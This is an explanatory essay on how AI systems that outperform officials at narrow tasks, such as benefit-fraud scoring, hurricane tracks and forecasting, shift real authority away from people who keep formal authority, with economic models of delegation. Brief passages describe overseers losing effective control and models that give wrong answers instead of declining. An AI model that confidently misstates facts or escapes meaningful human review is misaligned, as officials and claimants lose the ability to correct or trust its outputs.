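# How AI that outperforms people in narrow fields changes who holds authority in government

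## What does the claim say, and what is authority?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen benefit claims, sort visa applications, direct police patrols and pick tax returns for audit. In many cases the law still names an official who decides, and the system only advises, ranks or flags. Some writers in law and philosophy argue that control over public decisions can still shift away from that official. Where a system does one part of the work better or faster than trained people, the official may keep the right to decide but lose the ability to exercise it. This can happen without a change in statute, even if the system is not better than people in general.

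The argument goes back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the assumption that people can always interrupt and redirect a machine because people made it. Machines act far faster and more precisely than people over a limited range of operation, so they can outdo people at a task without being more intelligent. Working out how a machine did a task may take people much longer than the task itself, in which case their criticism comes too late to matter.

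Wiener compared the overseer's position with a nervous disorder. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles but falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are. Similarly, a working off switch does not help an owner who learns too late that the machine should be stopped. In another of the article's examples, the owner of a bottle factory sets it to produce as much as possible, and goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. This failure requires neither an intelligent machine nor one that acts in a split second.

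The article's main example was a checkers (draughts) program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM. It scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. Between games it reviewed the record and changed the weights to favour those associated with wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, on Today in Science History, quotes his argument that a machine has no will and that, apart from the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from the programmer's by rules the programmer wrote. The press took an interest, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 headline in which IBM experts assure readers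 that electronic brains offer no threat.

Wiener took up the objection in a later book, *God and Golem, Inc*. Samuel had, in one sense, built the program's skill into it, but he had not foreseen all its habits, or he would have had no trouble beating it. Instead, it beat him fairly consistently for a considerable period. Wiener also reports that Samuel won again after more instruction and practice. The episode supports both sides, since the program did escape Samuel's control for a while, and he regained it because he had time to study.

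Samuel and Wiener were partly answering different questions. Samuel asked whose purposes the machine serves, and Wiener asked whether those people can step in before the machine has finished. Wiener agreed that the purpose comes from outside the machine, and he advised being quite sure of it beforehand. In the bottle factory, every purpose came from the owner, who still went bankrupt. Samuel (1981), commenting on an older paper of Wiener's in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still called the fears "largely unjustified", though he added that Wiener in 1952 had greatly underestimated what computers would do. A person can evidently accept nearly everything about the performance of machines and still reject the conclusion about control.

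### Three claims in one

The modern version of the argument combines claims about performance, control and justification, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

The claim about performance is that an AI system does some task more accurately, faster, in greater volume or at lower cost than trained people. Researchers can test this by giving the system and the people the same cases and comparing their answers, provided somebody knows the correct answers.

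The claim about control is that the official loses effective control of the decision as a result. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) holds that AI systems already function as decision-makers "even when humans formally retain final authority", and that some act at speeds or scales that rule out meaningful oversight of individual cases. It also classes such systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Others dispute that classification, and the claim about control does not require it. An experimenter can test for control by changing the AI's recommendation while keeping the case the same, and counting how often the decision changes with it. To show that better performance caused the shift, the experimenter would also need to find that the effect grows as the system gets better or faster.

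The claim about justification is that the usual grounds for accepting public authority no longer fit once control has moved. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government tacitly assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. Citizens have to be able to follow the reasons officials give them, recognise arbitrary treatment and judge an authority's record. Rost checks a hypothetical superintelligence with binding but bounded powers against six requirements, including accountability and the possibility of correction, and finds structural failures on four. That result does not transfer directly to a fraud-scoring program. Rost treats central banks, courts and regulators as cases where the gap in ability is real but bounded, and where delegation works because legislatures can still monitor the body,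 assess it and take its powers back. Today's systems fall between a central bank and Rost's hypothetical. How far the usual grounds still apply to them is partly a question of fact, such as whether a court can follow a system's explanation, and partly a moral question that experiments cannot settle.

Any of the three can hold without the others. An agency may buy an excellent system that its staff ignore. Control may also pass to a poor system. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe that people often treat AI outputs as reliable even when these are incomplete or invented. That reliance is enough to give the system influence. Wiener, interviewed for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, called the danger of computers getting the upper hand "essentially intellectual laziness", which does not require a superior machine.

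### Power and the kinds of authority

Suppose a claimant asks for an advance on their first benefit payment. A system assesses the file and recommends refusal, but the refusal takes effect only when a benefits officer signs it.

Britain has something close to this. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* is an official record of a machine-learning classifier that assesses requests for advances on the country's main working-age benefit before any payment goes out. It gives each claimant a risk score and flags those above a threshold for staff to review, according to the legal magazine Counsel. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, dates the program to 2021 and found it still in use this April. The department's policy, as quoted in PublicTechnology's *DWP amends personal data guidance to reflect use of ‘automated processing’*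 (2023), is that a final decision to deny a payment "always involves a human agent". The verb leaves open how much the human contributes. (The imagined officer's system goes a step further than the British one, since it recommends an outcome and does more than flag a file.)

Power over someone is the broadest of the relevant ideas. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, defines it as the ability to get another agent to do what they otherwise would not, by affecting their interests, their options, or their beliefs and desires. The officer has power over the claimant's interests, because a refusal may mean unpaid rent. Whoever controls the recommendation has some power over what the officer believes. Lazar measures power by its degree (how large and robust the effects are), its scope (how much of a life they reach) and its concentration (how many people are subject to it). Someone can have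 power over another person without any right to it, as a mugger does over a victim.

Authority involves the right to decide, and *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes that right from its effective use. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, which may come from law, contract or office. Real authority is effective control over what is decided. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors that top executives may dominate, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole, both economists, trace the idea to the sociologist Max Weber, who saw that officials may control much of the machinery of administration without owning any of it. Aghion and Tirole explain the difference by who has information, because a superior who can always overrule a subordinate will hold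 back when the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

The officer in the example always has formal authority. She also has real authority if her decision depends on her own judgment, meaning that she reads the file and would have paid had it shown something different. If she signs whatever appears on the screen, real authority lies with the system or with the people who set it up. The paperwork is the same in both cases, and even a tally of overruled recommendations is weak evidence of who has real authority, because an officer who studies every file and finds the system right each time overrules nothing.

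Epistemic authority is standing to be believed on a subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) contrasts a doctor's diagnosis, which is a reason to believe something, with a directive, which is a reason to do something. Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) adopts a definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger that makes this standing relative to a person, a subject, a time and a purpose. The authority must be in a much better position to know than the person relying on it, and that person must correctly believe that it is able and prepared to help. The same system may therefore be an epistemic authority for a new recruit but not for a fraud investigator with twenty years' experience, or on forged payslips but not on family hardship. A system that the officer trusts by mistake has no epistemic authority on this definition, though it may well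 have real authority over her decisions.

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can qualify as an authority. Some say an authority must hold beliefs and be able to give its reasons, while others, including Lange, require only superior reliability. Lange argues that the system's verdict should count as one strong reason among the officer's own rather than replace them. On this view, the officer should defer by default to a system with a well-established record. She should withhold or revisit that deference when the question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated, when the system shows bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when she knows something the system probably did not consider, such as a hospital letter that arrived after it scored the claim.

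An authority is legitimate when the people subject to it have good reason to accept its right to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many writers outside political philosophy, following Weber, call an authority legitimate when people by and large accept it, whether or not they should. On the stricter sense, most theorists agree that a legitimate directive gives people a reason to comply that depends on its source and not on its content. If a benefits officer refuses a claim in error, the claimant may still have to treat the refusal as binding until an appeal succeeds. A stranger who guesses every entitlement correctly still has no right to decide anyone's claim. A system's accuracy therefore bears directly only on whether its decisions are correct, not on whether it has the right to make them. The arrangement claimants are asked to accept also includes the chance to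 object. The British minister Western (2026), in *Social Security Benefits*, told Parliament that the department uses automated decisions in some areas and tells people how to ask for a human review.

### Speed, scale and accuracy

A system can outperform officials in speed, scale or accuracy. Each affects officials differently, but people often don't say which they mean.

A system's speed reduces an officer's authority when its decisions take effect before anyone can examine them. If the system scores a file in a millisecond but the file then waits on her desk for review, she loses no authority. If the payment or refusal goes out at once and is hard to undo, she is like Wiener's driver, whose car has hit the wall by the time he reacts. The remedy is to delay the decision where the case allows it, but a claimant with no money for food can't wait long.

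AI can shift authority through scale. The British model profiled around one million people in a single year, according to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* by Big Brother Watch, a civil-liberties group that campaigns against such systems. Reading a million files at twenty minutes each would take about 330,000 hours, or the full-time work of some 200 officers. A large department could hire that many, so the shift depends partly on how it chooses to spend its budget. Authority also moves upward, because once staff look only at files above a threshold, whoever sets the threshold decides which claimants get human attention, and one setting applies to everybody. Lazar argues that a small influence on each of very many people can add up to a great deal of power over the group, as when a slight push to every voter tips an evenly divided election. Low cost adds to the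 effect by making this volume affordable.

Greater accuracy can shift control from an officer to an AI system even when she has only one file to review and a whole afternoon to do it. Suppose that on 100 yes-or-no cases the system is right 90 times and the officer 80, and that both are right in 75. They disagree in 20 cases, and the system is right in 15 of those. If she knows only that they disagree on a case, she does better to accept the system's answer, although this means giving up the five cases in which she was right. Better evidence about which cases those are might help her, but more staff and longer deadlines will not.

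Accuracy also has to be measured against a standard. Wiener observed in *God and Golem, Inc* that a learning machine can take over any function with a clear, objective test of merit, such as winning in checkers. The British model learned from the department's own data on past fraudulent claims, so a high accuracy score would mean it is good at finding more of what the department had already found. There is no clear, objective test for whether a family's hardship deserves an exception.

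The word "narrow" causes some confusion because it can describe either a system or the field in which it excels. A classifier that scores benefit claims is a narrow system, since it does nothing else. The leading AI models of 2026 are general-purpose, so the same model writes software, reads medical scans and drafts legal letters. But their abilities are uneven, and one model may beat specialists in one field and fall short of them in the next. Narrow superiority therefore means superiority in a particular field, and a general-purpose model can have it in many fields at once. Samuel's program was also uneven, playing clumsily in the endgame, but the boundaries between strong and weak areas now shift quickly. Lange's paper, relying on a 2024 survey, still lists competition-level mathematics among AI's weak subjects, and models have since mastered it. An officer who learned last year where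 her system was unreliable may now trust it too much or too little.

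## In which fields that governments rely on does AI already outperform people?

The best evidence that AI outperforms trained people at work governments depend on comes from forecasting, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. AI now predicts hurricane paths better than official US forecasters, and it predicts world events about as well as the best people. At finding software flaws and sorting public submissions, its lead is mainly in volume, speed and cost. Armies also use AI to propose targets, and mathematicians use it to write proofs that a computer can check. People still hold formal authority in all of these fields.

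### World events

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal contest called the Metaculus Cup. Hundreds of entrants give probabilities for questions that will be settled within months, such as whether an American state will restrict the building of data centres. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

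These systems run on large language models, the general-purpose text models behind chatbots. Some builders have models from several companies research different parts of a question and then debate the answer. Builders can also give a system only the data from before a past event, test how well it forecasts the event, change its instructions and try again. A person can't practise on an election this way if they remember the result.

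One win in an open forecasting contest is weak evidence of general ability. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting firm Preseen likens such results to exhibition matches. Metaculus's FutureEval series is a stricter test, which pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, but if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935).

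The bots trailed the professionals by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. About a year later, in spring 2026, the gap was only 1.25 points, although a result this close doesn't prove that the teams are equal.

The tie also applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points below the professionals, and four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. A ministry that bought an AI forecaster without checking its record could do much worse than one that hired people.

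Forecasters disagree about whether AI has caught up with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that it probably has, on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It says language models have not matched its forecasters in client work, though it admits that the sample is small. It also argues that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the news doesn't justify a change. Finally, it says that Metaculus's professional forecasters have led the bots by a large margin, which was true of most rounds up to mid-2025 but not of the two rounds in 2026.

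AI's forecasting results may come more from speed than from good judgment. The Preseen forecaster thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than a person's, but its half an hour of research would take a person a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. A human forecaster with a deadline would often have to rely on intuition instead.

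Policy usually requires conditional forecasts, which are harder. For example, a minister might ask how crime would change if the government cut police budgets instead of leaving them alone. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year ago and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute think it still trails top superforecasters on conditional questions. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead, because it doesn't separate cause from correlation. War is more likely in years when governments mobilise troops, but this is partly because governments mobilise when they already expect war, so a minister can't infer from the forecast what mobilising would cause.

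Whoever acts on a forecast holds the formal authority in this field. The AI forecasting firm Mantic has already worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Officials who use such forecasts will find it hard to tell whether a single forecast was wrong. If a system gives an event a 20% chance and the event happens, the forecast may still have been sound, so officials need a long run of forecasts to judge the system's accuracy. They can't score a conditional forecast if its condition isn't met.

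### Hurricanes

The U.S. Code's *Duties of Secretary of Commerce* puts the Secretary in charge of weather forecasts and storm warnings. The Secretary has delegated these functions to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Every six hours, NOAA's National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast of each storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead. If a storm threatens the coast, the centre issues a watch about 48 hours before dangerous winds are expected and a warning about 36 hours before.

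After each season the centre compares its forecasts with what the storms did. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers 2025, the first season in which the centre used AI models in live forecasting. It scores the official forecasts and a Google DeepMind model on the same cases. "Track" in the table means the path of the storm's centre.

| Average error in 2025 | Official forecast | DeepMind model |
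|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 3 days ahead | 81.4 nautical miles | 66.5 nautical miles |
| Atlantic track, 5 days ahead | 168.5 nautical miles | 173.1 nautical miles |
| Eastern Pacific track, 3 days ahead | 52.6 nautical miles | 45.3 nautical miles |
| Eastern Pacific track, 5 days ahead | 111.9 nautical miles | 87.3 nautical miles |
| Atlantic wind speed, 3 days ahead | 14.6 knots | 14.6 knots |
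| Eastern Pacific wind speed, 3 days ahead | 10.5 knots | 12.9 knots |

Three days ahead, the model's track error was 18% smaller than the centre's in the Atlantic and 14% smaller in the eastern Pacific. Cangialosi and colleagues call the model's short-range lead in the Atlantic slight, which understates an 18% gap. At five days, the model was 22% better in the Pacific and 3% worse in the Atlantic. But the five-day averages come from only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, many of them successive forecasts of the same storm, so results could easily differ in another season.

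The model's wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as the centre's in the Atlantic and less accurate in the eastern Pacific at every range. The centre also beat its computer models at predicting rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots within a day. That comparison covers 2023 to 2025, but the centre had the DeepMind model only in 2025, so it is mostly evidence about older models.

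The official forecasters could consult the DeepMind model for much of the 2025 season, but its unedited output beat their track forecasts. They had reasons not to copy it, since the model was new, some AI systems did not deliver their results reliably in time, and nobody knew beforehand how well it would do. The official forecasts were also very good. For Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, the centre's average five-day track error was about half its recent norm, according to NOAA, and DeepMind's was comparable or slightly smaller.

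The centre published its 2025 figures in March 2026, so it has yet to publish official figures for the 2026 season. James Franklin, a former branch chief there, has compiled preliminary figures. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives his results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's five-day track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30%, while its wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports from Franklin's updated data that the model was still ahead on track in mid-October.

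Most of this season's evidence on hurricanes comes from the Pacific, since the Atlantic produced only one, Isaias, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). Three days ahead, DeepMind forecast the time of Isaias's landfall in Florida to within a few hours, while the traditional American and European systems, which solve the equations of atmospheric physics, put it a day or more too late. Lowry takes this comparison from HurriLab, a company founded by Wallace Hogsett, who had led the adoption of AI models at the hurricane centre.

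While still at the National Hurricane Center, Wallace Hogsett urged the public to rely on its official forecast. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), he called that forecast more skilful and consistent than any individual model. The track figures for 2025 don't support his claim about skill, at least against DeepMind's model.

The claim about consistency is stronger. Forecasters change their predictions gradually, and Local 10 explains that the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy to do so, because officials planning a large evacuation need a steady forecast. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind had the smaller average error, but its predicted path jumped about from run to run. Franklin judged that the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner and more steadily. How much accuracy to trade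 for steadiness depends on how much false alarms and late changes harm the people in the storm's path, which forecast errors don't measure.

The centre's specialists therefore still choose among the models and blend them. Dan Brown, the centre's head of operations, argues in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that the specialists matter more than ever, partly because they use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. But DeepMind's influence has grown. In 2026 the centre added DeepMind's model to some of its "consensus aids", which combine the output of several models. A forecaster who uses one of these aids now partly relies on DeepMind even without opening its forecast.

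Success with one AI model doesn't carry over to others. The European weather centre's AI model forecast storm tracks well in 2025 but did worse on wind speed than a simple estimate from past storms. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the wind speed error to about a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms. So far the correction applies only to single forecasts, not to the sets of forecasts that professionals prefer.

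### Software flaws

Governments run their services on software that other people write, and attackers get in through its flaws. The technology site Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, which suggests that the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled.

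These counts show that AI finds many flaws, but not whether it outperforms a skilled human researcher given the same code and time, because they didn't come from a test that compared the two.

Fixing flaws is a separate job, and progress on it is mixed. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Other software has fewer people maintaining it. The AI company Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% had therefore been fixed, though some of the reports may have been recent.

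The maintainers decide whether a report of a flaw is valid and how to repair the code, and the agencies that use the software decide when to install the repair. AI has left maintainers with more reports waiting for review and agencies with more repairs waiting to be installed. Maintainers discover that a report is false when they try to reproduce the flaw, but a flaw that the AI missed may stay hidden until somebody uses it in an attack.

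### Public submissions

Before changing a policy, governments often invite comments from anyone affected. The British government's Consult tool sorts the replies by theme. It reportedly sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. At three minutes per response, people would have needed 2,500 hours to read them all.

The experts' checks took 22 hours for 50,000 responses, or less than two seconds each, so they can't have reread everything. They could have examined a sample or checked whether the themes made sense. Such checks can catch a common mistake but may miss an objection that only a few people raised.

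When an AI tool sorts consultation responses by theme, its speed and cost are easy to measure. Accuracy is harder to measure because two careful readers may file the same letter under different themes. The minister or department that opened the consultation still has the authority to decide the policy. But if the tool puts someone's objection in the wrong group, that person and the minister may never find out.

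### Where AI still falls short

Governments also fund research, so they have to choose between proposals before the results are known. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this skill on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score 50%, and with so few pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points either way. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reran the test in November and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

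Models that match professional forecasters can therefore still judge research poorly. This may be because forecasters build a track record within months, whereas it may take years to learn whether a research proposal was good. Because of this delay, the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal is better.

Leading models also differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this as the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's tests in late October found 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

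Each percentage is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. The one with a rate of 59% gives about 18 wrong answers and declines to answer the other 12, while the one with a rate of 4% gives about one wrong answer and declines to answer 29. Both answer the same number correctly, but an official can rely on the second with far less checking.

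The table sets out how the four fields differ in what AI does better and in how soon a mistake comes to light.

| Field | Kind of superiority | Holder of formal authority | How soon errors show |
|---|---|---|---|
| World events | Speed of research; accuracy about level with the best people | The minister or official who acts on the forecast | After months, and only over many forecasts |
| Hurricanes | Accuracy on the storm's path | The US Secretary of Commerce, acting through NOAA | Within about five days |
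| Software flaws | Volume | Maintainers, who fix the code; agencies, which install the fix | False reports on checking; missed flaws perhaps only after an attack |
| Public submissions | Speed and cost | The minister or department that ran the consultation | Possibly never |

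## How does better information turn into control over a decision?

Even a diligent official who is free to reject a system's advice may have good reason to accept it. Aghion and Tirole show why with a model of superiors and subordinates, and other economists have since added an AI to that model.

### Why a superior approves what she cannot judge

In the model, a principal has formal authority to choose a project, and an agent investigates the options for her. The principal might be a minister choosing a policy or a benefits officer settling a claim. At first, all the options look alike to both of them. One option would give the principal her largest gain, B. One, possibly the same one, would give the agent his largest private benefit, b, such as an easier workload or a better career. At least one is so bad that picking at random would be worse than doing nothing, which gives both zero.

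Two numbers between 0 and 1, α and β, measure how closely the principal's and the agent's interests agree. The principal receives B from her own favourite option and αB on average from the agent's, so α = 0.8 means that his favourite is worth 80% as much to her as her own. Likewise, the agent receives b from his own favourite and βb on average from hers.

The principal and the agent can each make an effort to find out what the options are worth. The principal learns all the payoffs with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The agent learns them with probability e. Each further increase in either probability takes more effort than the last.

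If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite and can ignore the agent. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite. She could do nothing, which gives her zero, or pick another option blindly, which loses on average. Approving the proposal gives her αB, so she approves it. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Their payoffs are:

- Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her effort
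- Agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − the cost of his effort

The agent has real authority when he is informed and the principal is not. This happens with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the principal is informed and e is the probability that the agent is. She then approves his proposal because she has no better option, whereas Wiener attributed the power of computers to intellectual laziness.

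She also decides how hard to investigate. Learning the payoffs gains her B if the agent would have found nothing, but only (1 − α)B if he would have proposed his favourite. The average gain is (1 − αe)B, and she adds effort until the burden of a little more would equal the gain from it. She therefore investigates less when the agent is better informed or shares more of her interests.

Suppose an AI system takes the agent's role. Its accuracy doesn't depend on how closely anyone supervises it, so e is fixed. Let B = 1 and α = 0.8, and suppose effort E lowers the official's payoff by E²/2, so that she chooses E = 1 − 0.8e. If the system knows the answer half the time, she finds out for herself 60% of the time, and the system controls 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of decisions. If it knows the answer 90% of the time, she finds out only 28% of the time, and it controls 0.72 × 0.9 = 65%. The system's control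 more than triples even though its knowledge less than doubles, because she does less research of her own.

*AI as Strategist* reaches a similar result with a different model, which describes how organisations come to follow a strategy. In that model, an AI needs less formal authority in the fields where its analysis is strongest. An AI can also gain control by drawing up the list of options. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that managers can then lose real authority even if they still sign every decision.

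Formal authority still has some value for an uninformed principal if the agent can prove what he knows. If one of the plausible options would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until he shows that his proposal isn't that one. Aghion and Tirole call information "hard" if the other side can check it immediately, without effort or expense. A payslip that contradicts a claim is hard information, but a risk score alone isn't, so an officer who sees only the score can't use her veto in this way.

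### Overload and urgency

Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that give subordinates more real authority while the superior keeps formal authority. Two of them, overload and urgency, correspond to the scale and speed of AI systems.

A principal is overloaded when she has too many subordinates or cases. If she has m cases and puts effort E into each, the burden on her depends on her total effort, mE. In the example above, where the system knows the answer 90% of the time, a principal with one case has a 28% chance of finding the answer herself. With ten cases, she makes the same total effort, so her chance in each falls to 2.8%. The system's share of decisions rises from 65% to 87%, even though it is no more accurate.

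Overloading managers has an advantage when their subordinates are people. A subordinate who expects less interference has more reason to investigate, because he is more likely to get his way. Aghion and Tirole even find that the best-run organisation always overloads its managers somewhat, because this makes its promise to leave subordinates alone credible. Overload doesn't have this advantage when the subordinate is a classifier, because a classifier works no harder when its manager is busy.

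How quickly overload sets in depends on how much one person can check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the management term "span of control" for the number of AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or error. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the problem to grow because computing keeps making tasks cheaper to automate, while checking still takes human time. They also warn against using AI to check AI, since both may miss the same mistakes.

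Urgency matters because investigating a proposal delays action. In this version of the model, the superior starts to investigate only when a proposal arrives, and she loses the benefit of acting until she stops. Suppose that a system proposes to an official where to send pumps during a flood. An hour of pumping is worth 1 at the best sites and 0.8 at the proposed ones. The official would need two hours on average to find the best sites, so she finds them at a constant rate of 0.5 per hour.

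Each hour she spends looking loses 0.8 in pumping, and success would gain her 0.2 for each hour that remains. More research is therefore worthwhile only while 0.5 × 0.2 × the hours remaining exceeds 0.8, so more than eight hours must remain. If the flood will last eight hours or less, she should approve the proposal at once. If it will last ten, she should look for two hours at most and then approve it.

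When a decision is urgent, organisations sometimes let a subordinate act first while his superior keeps the right to stop him later. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. Stopping a project that has begun is expensive, so the superior steps in only when she would lose more by letting it continue.

### Adding an AI to the model

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to an organisation that employs both a person and an AI. The organisation is the principal and the person is the agent. In government, they might be a benefits department and one of its officers. The AI replaces the department's own research. It learns all the payoffs with a probability E that everyone knows, requires no effort, and recommends the option the department prefers.

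The department first gives formal authority to either the officer or the AI. The officer then decides how much effort to put in, at a cost of g. Her probability of being informed is h if she has formal authority and a if the AI has it.

With the officer formally in charge, she picks her own favourite when she is informed. When she isn't, she accepts the AI's recommendation if there is one. The payoffs are:

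- Department: hαB + (1 − h)EB
- Officer: hb + (1 − h)Eβb − g(h)

With the AI formally in charge, it picks the department's favourite when it is informed. The officer's choice goes through only when the AI has found nothing:

- Department: EB + (1 − E)aαB
- Officer: Eβb + (1 − E)ab − g(a)

The officer adds effort until the marginal cost, written g′, equals what a little more effort gains her:

- Officer in charge: g′(h) = (1 − βE)b
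- AI in charge: g′(a) = (1 − E)b

Both right-hand sides fall as E rises, so a better AI always reduces the officer's effort. If she is in charge, her research matters less because the AI gives her something worth βb when she finds nothing. If the AI is in charge, it uses her research in only a fraction 1 − E of cases. Since β is at most 1, she never works harder under the AI's authority than under her own. Athey and colleagues compare the result to falling asleep at the wheel.

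If E is less than α, the department should give the AI formal authority when:

(1 − E) / (1 − E/α) ≥ h/a

The left side grows as the AI improves and as the officer's interests move away from the department's. The right side measures how much harder she works when she is in charge. Once E reaches α, the AI should have formal authority no matter how hard she would work.

### A worked example

Let B = b = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.5, and let effort again cost half its square, so that the marginal cost of effort equals the effort itself. The officer's effort is then h = 1 − 0.5E if she is in charge and a = 1 − E if the AI is. Putting these into the department's payoffs gives:

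- Officer in charge: 0.8(1 − 0.5E) + 0.5E × E = 0.8 − 0.4E + 0.5E²
- AI in charge: E + 0.8(1 − E)² = 0.8 − 0.6E + 0.8E²

Without an AI, the officer makes full effort and the department gets 0.8.

When the officer is formally in charge and E = 0.6, her effort is 0.7, so she picks the project in 70% of cases. She is uninformed in the other 30%, and the AI has an answer in 60% of those, or 18% of all cases. Between them they pick a project in 88% of cases, and the AI's share of those is 18/88, or about 20%.

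| AI's chance of knowing the answer (E) | Officer's effort when in charge | AI's share of projects when the officer is in charge | Department's payoff, officer in charge | Department's payoff, AI in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | 0% | 0.800 | n/a |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 5% | 0.725 | 0.692 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 20% | 0.740 | 0.728 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 42% | 0.845 | 0.908 |

When E triples from 0.3 to 0.9, the AI's share of decisions grows more than eightfold, although the officer keeps formal authority throughout. The share never passes one half in this example, because even if the AI always knew the answer, the officer would still do enough research to impose her own preferred option half the time.

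The department gains from giving the AI formal authority when 0.8 − 0.6E + 0.8E² exceeds 0.8 − 0.4E + 0.5E², which simplifies to 0.3E² > 0.2E, or E > 2/3. At E = 2/3, the department gets about 0.756 either way, but the AI picks 25% of the projects if the officer is in charge and 86% if the AI is. When E is slightly above 2/3, a department could therefore transfer most of its officers' control to the AI for a small gain in performance.

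With the AI in charge, the department gets more than the 0.8 it would get without an AI only if 0.8E² > 0.6E, or E > 0.75. With the officer in charge, E must exceed 0.8. Below E = 0.75, the department does worse than it would without the AI, because the officer's lost effort lowers the result by more than the AI's answers raise it. At E = 0.4, the best it can get is 0.72, which is 10% less than without the AI.

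This loss depends on how well the officer performed before the AI was introduced. In the example, she always knew the answer, which is hard to match. If b is 0.5 instead of 1, she has less reason to make an effort and knows the answer only half the time. The department then gets 0.4 without an AI. With an AI and the officer in charge, it gets 0.4 + 0.3E + 0.25E², so even a weak AI helps. The AI's share of decisions is also higher, at 29%, 53% and 70% for the three values of E in the table. The shift in control therefore depends less on the officer's initial performance than the loss does, and it can be larger where the AI helps more.

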